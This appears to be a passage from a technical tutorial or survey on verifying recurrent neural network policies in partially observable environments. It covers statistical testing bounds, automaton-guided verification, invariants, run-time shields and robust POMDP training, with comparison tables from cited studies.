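If n runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million runs without a failure. The corridor network with its threshold at −0.0001 fails in one run in 21,000, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 63,000 runs.

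If some of the runs do fail, we need a formula that allows for failures. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which says how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. Estimating the failure probability to within 0.006 with 95% confidence takes

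ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.006²) ≈ 51,000 runs,

about a hundred times as many as a test with no failures needs for the same figure.

The bound covers only what can happen within the length of a simulated run. This hardly matters in the corridor, where a limit of 600 steps cuts off almost no runs, but it matters a great deal for a robot that patrols forever. If the robot crashes with probability one in a million at each step, it has a 74% chance of completing 512 runs of 600 steps each without crashing, even though it is certain to crash eventually.

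The bound also assumes that we test one network once. Suppose someone keeps retraining and testing until a network passes, and every candidate fails in 1% of runs. Each candidate has a 0.6% chance of passing all 512 runs, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of 100 candidates passes.

### Using an automaton to look for failures

Random runs are inefficient for finding rare failures. An extracted automaton can guide the search, even if it is a poor copy of the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use one this way for networks that accept or reject strings, where the specification lists strings the network must not accept. Their procedure, property-directed verification, has four steps.

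1. The learning algorithm L* queries the network and builds a first automaton.
2. A model checker looks for a forbidden string that the automaton accepts. If there is one, the program runs the network on it.
3. If the network accepts the string too, the program reports a failure and stops. If not, the automaton is wrong, and L* uses the string to correct it.
4. If the automaton accepts no forbidden string, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. L* uses any such string to correct the automaton. If the program finds none, it reports that the network meets the specification.

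A failure from step 3 is certain because the network itself produced it, but the positive verdict in step 4 is statistical, of a kind called probably approximately correct (PAC). In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021), the user chooses a distribution over strings, an error limit ε and a risk δ. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the automaton and the network disagree on a string drawn from that distribution with probability at most ε. If the automaton meets the specification, the network can violate it only on strings where the two disagree, so the same bound applies to violations.

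L* may propose many automata before one passes, which raises the same problem as retraining a network until it passes a test. The remedy is to test each new automaton on more strings. The i-th one has to agree with the network on

(i · ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

random strings. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 369 strings for the first automaton and 993 for the tenth. A bad automaton then passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i. These risks add up to at most δ, however many automata L* proposes.

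Mayr and colleagues leave out the model checker and have L* learn only the strings on which the network violates the requirement. If the resulting automaton accepts nothing, violations have a probability of at most ε, again with confidence 1 − δ. If it accepts something, the network certainly violates the requirement, since L* creates an accepting state only after a query has found a violation. The automaton then describes the network's errors. L* might never finish on a network that no finite automaton describes, so Mayr and colleagues limit the number of states.

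Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 30 LSTM networks they had trained on random automata, using 138 specifications in total and allowing ten minutes per run.

| Method | Violations found | Average time (s) | Average queries to the network | Average length of failing string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 | 3,701,916 | 7 |
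| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 | 28,318 | 11 |

Extracting a full automaton before checking it was by far the worst way to find failures. Those automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for property-directed verification, which refines its automaton only as far as the specification requires. Random testing took longer than property-directed verification but found 13 more violations. The PAC guarantee allows such misses, as long as the violations are rare enough.

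The automaton can also help find more failures from a single one. If the failing string passes through a loop in the automaton, the program repeats the loop up to 100 times and runs the network on each new string. For 81 of the 109 failures, the network also failed on more than 20 of these longer strings. In the leaky corridor network, the shortest failing history is the cue R, 22 corridor steps and a junction. The loop is the corridor step, and the network also fails on every longer corridor.

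A specification such as P≥0.99(◇ goal) tolerates some failures, so one failing history is not enough to prove a violation. Several can be, if their probabilities add up to more than 0.01. Corridors of 22, 23 and 24 steps after the cue R have a combined probability of 0.0133, so three queries to the leaky network are enough to prove that it violates the specification.

The weak point of a PAC guarantee is its dependence on the distribution of test strings. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw each symbol uniformly at random and stop after each one with a fixed probability. If we drew corridor histories this way from the four observations (cue L, cue R, corridor and junction), a string that exposes the leaky network would need cue R, then at least 22 consecutive corridor steps, then the junction. The probability of drawing such a string is below 10⁻¹⁴. The network would therefore pass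 almost any test of this kind, although it fails in 4.9% of its real runs. Carr and colleagues accordingly object that this line of work does not verify a network's behaviour in a POMDP.

The choice of strings also affects how many violations the search finds. In a second experiment with a 300-second limit, property-directed verification found 94 violations with uniformly random strings and 109 with strings generated from the current automaton. It found only 30 when it favoured strings on which the network was close to undecided.

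For a policy, the natural distribution is over its own runs, which we can sample by letting the network act in the POMDP. Then ε is an upper bound on the probability that a run fails, as in plain simulation. The automaton helps find failures faster, but it doesn't strengthen the result when none are found.

### Verifying the network itself

Since the corridor has only two histories of each length, we can run the network on all 100 histories with fewer than 50 corridor steps instead of sampling at random. Only corridors of 50 or more steps remain unchecked, and their total probability is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. For the leaky network, the failures among the 100 histories have a total probability of 0.047, so its probability of success lies between 0.948 and 0.953. A network that gets all 100 right succeeds with probability at least 0.995. To show that it meets a requirement of 0.999, we would have to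 raise the limit from 50 to 66 steps, and we could not prove that it succeeds with probability 1 however high we set the limit.

Most POMDPs have too many histories to check one by one, because each history can branch at every step. A controller avoids this problem because histories that end in the same environment state and memory node share a single state in the induced Markov chain. In a recurrent network, each of these histories may produce a slightly different hidden state, so they stay separate.

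Constraint solvers can check many histories at once. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) unrolls a recurrent network of rectified linear units over a fixed number of steps. Each unit becomes a few linear inequalities and a binary variable that records whether its input is positive. A solver then searches for a starting state from which the run violates the specification. If it finds none, no violation can occur within those steps. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of units, and each additional step adds another copy of every unit.

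Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies of the network by using an invariant, a statement about the memory that is true at the start and that every update preserves. In their example, a memory unit starts at 0. At each step it adds an input between −3 and 3, and replaces a negative result with 0. They guess that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1). This is true at step 1, when the memory is 0. If it is true at step t, the next value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it is also true at step t + 1. The output equals the updated memory, so it can't exceed 15 within five steps. Checking the invariant takes only one copy of the network, however many steps it covers.

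They tested this on networks that recognise speakers by voice. On a small network and a property over 180 steps, their program needed 2.5 seconds, while a program that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks of about 220 neurons, their program proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties. The other 931 remained undecided, because a failed proof can mean either that the property is false or that it is true but needs a better invariant. The program tries only bounds that grow in proportion to time, and these become loose over long sequences.

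The proof that the tanh(2h) network never loses the cue also uses an invariant, namely that h stays at or above 0.5 after the cue L and at or below −0.5 after R. The proof therefore covers the long corridors that unrolling leaves undecided. The leaky network has no such invariant, because its memory crosses the threshold.

Another approach is to enclose the hidden states in boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each memory number. The boxes can grow much faster than the true set of hidden states. For example, if each update rotates a pair of memory numbers by 45 degrees, the true set stays the same size, but each new upright box is √2 times as wide as the last. After 20 updates, the box is 1,024 times too wide and probably useless.

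In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) reduce such errors by splitting intervals at zero. A rectified linear unit is hard to enclose tightly when its input may be negative or positive, but it is exactly linear on either side of zero. Each split creates more cases to check, so they split only at the time steps that contribute most to the property. The method proved more properties with splitting than without it, though for image classifiers rather than policies.

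Hosseini and colleagues give the most general of these methods for policies. For specifications with a deadline, they propagate boxes through the network and the environment together, which is fast but can only return "true" or "unknown", and they use an exact constraint solver where the boxes are too loose. For specifications without a deadline, they look for invariants and for paths that return to an earlier point. Such a path can repeat forever, which gives an infinite run that may violate the formula. They report that their method is up to ten times as fast as earlier ones on deadline problems, and that it is the first to verify properties without a deadline for agents with memory. Since the general problem is undecidable, their search can't succeed on every network.

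Two obstacles remain for the recurrent policies in this field. Most of them are LSTMs or GRUs, whose gates use smooth functions that a linear-constraint solver can only approximate. The solvers also don't compute probabilities. A violating run that they find might have a probability of one in a billion, in which case the network could still meet a required probability of 0.99.

### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

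We can block unsafe actions instead of proving that the network chooses safe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) does this with a shield, a program that removes unsafe actions from the policy's choices at each step.

The shield tracks the set of states the environment could be in, given the observations and actions so far. This set, called the belief support, doesn't record how likely each state is. In the corridor example, observing the cue R leaves only the state cue-R in the set. After a step forward, the state could be corridor-R or junction-R, and the next observation shows which. When the agent sees the junction, the set contains only junction-R.

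A set is winning if some policy that starts from it avoids all bad states and reaches the goal, both with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is winning. At junction-R, a left turn leads to failure, so the shield allows only the right turn. With the shield, the leaky network turns right however far its memory has decayed, and it succeeds with probability 1.

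A short induction proves that the shield keeps the run out of bad states. The run starts in a winning set, every allowed action leads to another winning set, and no winning set contains a bad state. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds for any architecture and any weights, even while the network is still learning. In effect, the shield is a finite-state machine built from the model of the environment instead of from the network, and it stores the information needed for safety.

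Guaranteeing that the agent reaches the goal requires another condition. If the agent could stand still in the corridor, the shield would allow it, because standing still is safe and leaves the goal within reach. A policy that stood still forever would obey the shield and never arrive. Carr and colleagues therefore require the policy to be fair, meaning that if it visits a state infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action there infinitely often. A network is fair if it always gives each allowed action at least some fixed positive probability. Even then, the agent may take arbitrarily long to reach the goal.

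A shield of this kind can't enforce a requirement such as P≥0.99. Suppose every turn at the junction goes wrong with probability 0.005, whatever the agent does. A good controller then succeeds with probability 0.995, and a model checker can prove that it meets the requirement. But no policy avoids failure with certainty, so the initial set is not winning and there is no safe action for the shield to allow.

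Requiring certainty makes it possible to compute shields. An algorithm can always decide whether a set is winning, but no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a probability of 0.99. The computation can still take exponential time, since a POMDP with |S| states has up to 2^|S| possible sets. In the experiments it took at most a few minutes, but the grid problems were fairly small. Carr and colleagues give a largest size of 4,232 states for Evade, in which an agent flees a faster robot, while Lexpop's largest model has 520,000. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this scaling problem by composing a shield from parts.

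Carr and colleagues trained agents on six problems with five learning algorithms, only one of which used an LSTM. The table gives the number of violations for the algorithm REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six problems. An episode can have at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
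| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem. The shield also made learning faster in most problems, because the agent no longer wasted episodes on crashes. In Obstacle, a maze with traps, an agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while the same agent with a shield reached the goal after about 47. The shield helped little in Evade, where a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

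The agents whose shield was gradually removed had trained safely for 1,000 episodes and then had time to adapt, but they still occasionally broke the specification. Shielded training made their networks much safer, but the guarantee holds only while the shield is running.

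## What if the model of the environment is wrong?

A model checker's proof assumes that the model's transition probabilities are correct. If they come from a few hundred measurements or an engineer's estimate, the real environment will differ from the model, and the proof may not hold there, depending on which probabilities are wrong.

In the corridor, the two-node controller doesn't rely on the length. If the corridor continues with probability q instead of 0.9, the equation for the correct node becomes

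x = q · x + (1 − q) · 1,

and the solution is x = 1 for every q below 1. Even at q = 0.999, with 999 corridor steps on average, the agent always reaches the goal. The probabilities of the two cues don't matter either. A requirement with a deadline is less forgiving. The corridor has fewer than 100 steps with probability 0.99997 if q = 0.9, but only with probability 0.63 if q = 0.99.

Now suppose the agent misreads the cue with probability 0.05. We model this by splitting each cue state into two, one that shows the true cue and one that shows the wrong cue. In 5% of runs, the controller enters the corridor in the wrong node and stays in that node until it takes the wrong turn. Its probability of success falls from 1 to 0.95, so it violates P≥0.99(◇ goal).

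No other controller could do better here, because the cue is the agent's only information. If the agent could stop and read the cue three times, with independent errors, a majority vote would be right with probability 0.993. But training with a perfect cue doesn't reward the extra readings, so a wrong model can lead to the wrong policy as well as a wrong proof.

### How much error can a controller tolerate?

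Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, start from a finished controller and calculate how wrong the observation probabilities can be before it loses more than a chosen amount of value. Each probability may be off by at most δ, and they look for the largest δ that keeps the loss within that amount. A larger δ allows more models, so the worst case can't improve, and a bisection search finds the limit. If the corridor model already includes a misreading rate of 0.01, the controller succeeds with probability 0.99. That probability can fall by 0.04 before it drops below 0.95, so the largest acceptable δ is 0.04.

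The method would miss the problem if the cue were always read correctly in the model. Kraske and colleagues assume that an observation with probability zero in the model also has probability zero in reality. The method would therefore rule out misread cues, and the two-node controller would seem to tolerate errors of any size.

Tolerance for model error varies widely between problems. In Tiger, an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger before opening one. An error of 0.0031 in the observation probabilities is enough to lower the controller's value by 5%. In a 5-by-5 version of RockSample, the same loss requires an error of 0.14, and no error of the permitted kind lowers the value by more than 35%.

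Finding the worst case is NP-hard if the error stays fixed during a run, but takes polynomial time if the error may depend on the whole history. The history-dependent case is easier because, for a finite-state controller, it is enough to let the error depend on the current memory node. The agent can only do worse under history-dependent errors, so the resulting δ is also safe for fixed ones. On a RockSample problem with 16,385 states, the computation took about half an hour.

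### Probabilities that range over intervals

We can require a controller to work for a whole set of models from the start, instead of measuring its tolerance afterwards. A robust POMDP gives each transition a range of probabilities. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses intervals with lower bounds above zero, so all models in the set have the same possible transitions and differ only in how likely those transitions are.

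To evaluate a controller, we imagine an opponent who picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. For a probability of success, the equation for each pair of environment state and memory node becomes

x(s, n) = min_P Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · x(s′, n′),

where the minimum is over all permitted distributions P and the sum is over all successor pairs. For an expected cost, the opponent maximises instead. In the corridor, let q range from 0.8 to 0.95 and the misreading rate from 0.01 to 0.05. The opponent gains nothing from q and sets the misreading rate to 0.05, so the two-node controller succeeds with probability at least 0.95 in every model in the set.

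The equation can be too pessimistic, because it lets the opponent choose different probabilities for the same environment state in different memory nodes. Suppose that the agent misreads the cue with probability 0.05, and that the goal switches sides as the agent enters the junction, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. A switch makes the run fail if the agent is in the correct node, but succeed if it is in the wrong one. If the switching probability must be the same in both nodes, the worst case is 0.1, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.86. If the opponent can choose separately for each node, it uses 0.1 in the correct node and 0.01 in the wrong one, which lowers the probability of success to 0.8555. Galesloot and colleagues prove that the equation never overestimates the worst-case value.

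Finding a good controller is much harder than checking one. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, show that, for every LTL formula, robust POMDPs are equivalent to games in which two players each see only part of the state. Therefore, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability in every model. It is still possible to decide, in exponential time, whether some policy can avoid a bad state with certainty.

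### Training against the worst model

Pessimistic iterative planning extends the extraction loop of Carr and colleagues to robust POMDPs. Galesloot and colleagues repeat these steps up to 50 times:

1. Pick one POMDP from the set, at first the one in the middle of the intervals.
2. Compute a QMDP policy for it and record 256 runs.
3. Train the network further to imitate that policy.
4. Extract a controller from the network.
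5. Compute the controller's worst-case cost over the whole set, and keep the best controller so far.
6. Use a linear program to find a model on which this controller does badly, and return to step 2 with that model.

The teacher in step 2 acts on its belief about the state, whereas the teacher of Carr and colleagues saw the state. A belief depends only on what the agent has seen and done, so the network can in principle learn to match all of the teacher's actions. But QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step, so the teacher doesn't act to gather information.

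Step 6 is a heuristic. The linear program picks one fixed probability per transition, but it gives all memory nodes equal weight, however rarely the controller is in them. At a corridor step in the switching-goal example, it would treat switching probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1 as equally bad, although only 5% of runs are in the wrong node. A poor choice can waste a round of training, but it can't lead to a false guarantee, because step 5 covers the whole set.

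For step 4, Galesloot and colleagues compared three ways of grouping the network's hidden states: k-means++ (k-means with better starting centres), a QBN trained after the network, and a QBN trained as part of it. In each case they filled in the controller's table by running the network from every node on every observation, so the table had no blanks.

The method was tested on four problems with 4,000 to 14,000 states. In Aircraft, the agent must avoid colliding with another aircraft, and the pilot's responsiveness is uncertain. The other three are grid problems with moving opponents, in which the probability of moving more than one cell at a time lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The table gives the median worst-case cost over 20 runs, so lower is better. The last column shows results for a network trained only on the model in the middle of the intervals, with a QBN trained afterwards.

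| Problem | k-means++ | QBN trained afterwards | QBN trained with network | Middle model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 103.30 | 102.95 | failed | 105.91 |
| Avoid | 18.51 | 20.19 | 19.90 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 37.61 | 37.96 | failed | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 56.20 | 79.71 | 66.00 | 110.47 |

Clustering, the oldest of these methods, did best overall. Training the QBN with the network was unstable and failed on two problems, though it beat training the QBN separately on the other two. When the QBN was trained separately, its reconstruction error rose as the network's imitation improved, so better networks were harder to compress.

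With the same kind of QBN, training on bad models lowered the worst-case cost on Aircraft and Intercept but raised it on Avoid and Evade. The reduction on Intercept was large. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that ignoring the uncertainty may be good enough on Evade.

They also compared their method with sequential convex programming (SCP), which optimises a controller of fixed size without a network. Their method did better on three of the four problems. On Aircraft, SCP's cost was 116.03 with three nodes and slightly higher with nine. But SCP took 19 minutes with three nodes, while their method took almost three hours in its slowest configuration. SCP with three nodes did better on Intercept, where the agent has to find a robot before it leaves the grid. That requires gathering information, and the QMDP teacher never chooses actions for that purpose.

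### A finite family of models

Intervals are a poor fit when the models differ in structure, for example when an obstacle could be in any of three places. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hidden-model POMDP for such cases. It is a finite family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. One member is the true environment throughout a run, but the agent doesn't know which. A controller's robust value is its value in the worst member.

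Suppose the family contains two corridors, one where the cue points towards the goal and one where it points away. The two-node controller succeeds with probability 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so its robust value is 0. A coin flip at the junction has a robust value of 1/2, which is the best possible because any policy that succeeds with probability p in one corridor succeeds with probability 1 − p in the other. If the agent could walk the corridor repeatedly, the result of its first turn would reveal which corridor it was in, but it would need extra memory to use that information.

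Building an induced Markov chain for every member of a large family is slow, and the largest family Galesloot and colleagues tested has 131,000 members. They use PAYNT to find the worst member without checking each one. They merge transitions that several members share, then build a single decision process in which an opponent may switch between members at every step. No member can be worse for the controller than this opponent, so PAYNT can rule out whole groups of members at once, much as it rules out groups of controllers when it searches for a policy.

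The RFPG algorithm improves a controller directly, without a neural network or an extraction step. It finds the model in the family where the controller performs worst, computes the exact gradient of the controller's value in that model, takes ten steps in the direction of improvement, and repeats the search. However, each gradient requires a calculation over the full state space.

### Robust Lexpop against RFPG

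The robust version of Lexpop runs its training and extraction steps in a similar loop. Hudák and colleagues start with a few randomly chosen members, usually six. They train the network on them, extract a controller, use PAYNT to find the member on which the controller performs worst, add that member to the training set, and train the same network again.

Newer members get more of the training. The simulator runs 256 environments in parallel, and each member gets 0.4 times as many as the one added after it. After several rounds, the newest member gets about 154, the one before it about 61, and the one from six rounds earlier less than one. This focuses training on the latest weakness, but the network could forget how to handle an older member, and PAYNT would then have to find that member again.

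The table shows the interquartile mean of each method's robust values over ten runs, after one hour. Higher values are better in every row.

| Family | Members | States | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
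| avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

RFPG does better on rover and obstacles-8-5, which have many members but so few states that exact gradients take little compute. Lexpop does better on the other five, but its lead on avoid is weak. Only its Alergia version is significantly better there, and RFPG's best single run beat the best run of either Lexpop version.

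The two widest gaps are partly due to RFPG's controllers having less memory. On drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, RFPG could not finish its first round, so Hudák and colleagues cut its controllers to a single node. SIG's controllers had about ten nodes on the drone family and five on moving_obstacles. These rows show that RFPG can't handle models of this size, but they don't show how well a one-node controller from Lexpop would have done. The comparison on avoid-large is fairer because RFPG could use up to four nodes there, and it still did much worse.

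### Random models instead of the worst ones

Training on random members would save the time it takes to find the worst one. Galesloot and colleagues tried this with RFPG. Random choices did almost as well on the network family, which has 140 members. On the family with 131,000 members, random choices produced much worse controllers, and the robust value fluctuated wildly during training.

When Hudák and colleagues used Lexpop on the drone-2-6-1 benchmark, training on random models was unstable, and the extracted controller's robust value was far below the network's value on its training models. Training on the worst model each time was steadier and narrowed the gap. In pessimistic iterative planning, networks trained on random models also did very badly on the Avoid benchmark.

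A likely reason is that a controller fails on only a few of the models. If it fails on five of the 3,200 drone models, a random choice finds one of them once in 640 rounds on average, while PAYNT finds the worst one every round.

### What the guarantee still assumes

The state space has to be finite whether the models come from intervals or from a finite family. Aircraft, for example, discretises a continuous problem, and the intervals cover the discretisation error only if they are wide enough.

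Verification also requires knowing the observation function. The modeler can include sensor noise in the transitions, as with the misread cue, but only if they know that the sensor can fail and what the agent sees when it does.

The set also has to contain the true environment. A finite family gives no guarantee for environments between its members. Suppose two doors are each open independently with the same unknown probability p, and a controller succeeds if both are open or both are shut. It always succeeds if p is 0 or 1, but only half the time if p is 1/2. An interval would include the values in between, though the true value could still lie outside it.

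Measurements can support the choice of interval. If the agent reads 300 test cues without an error, its misreading rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule for tests without failures. The two-node controller then meets P≥0.99(◇ goal) with the same confidence, as long as the sensor works as well in the corridor as it did in the test.
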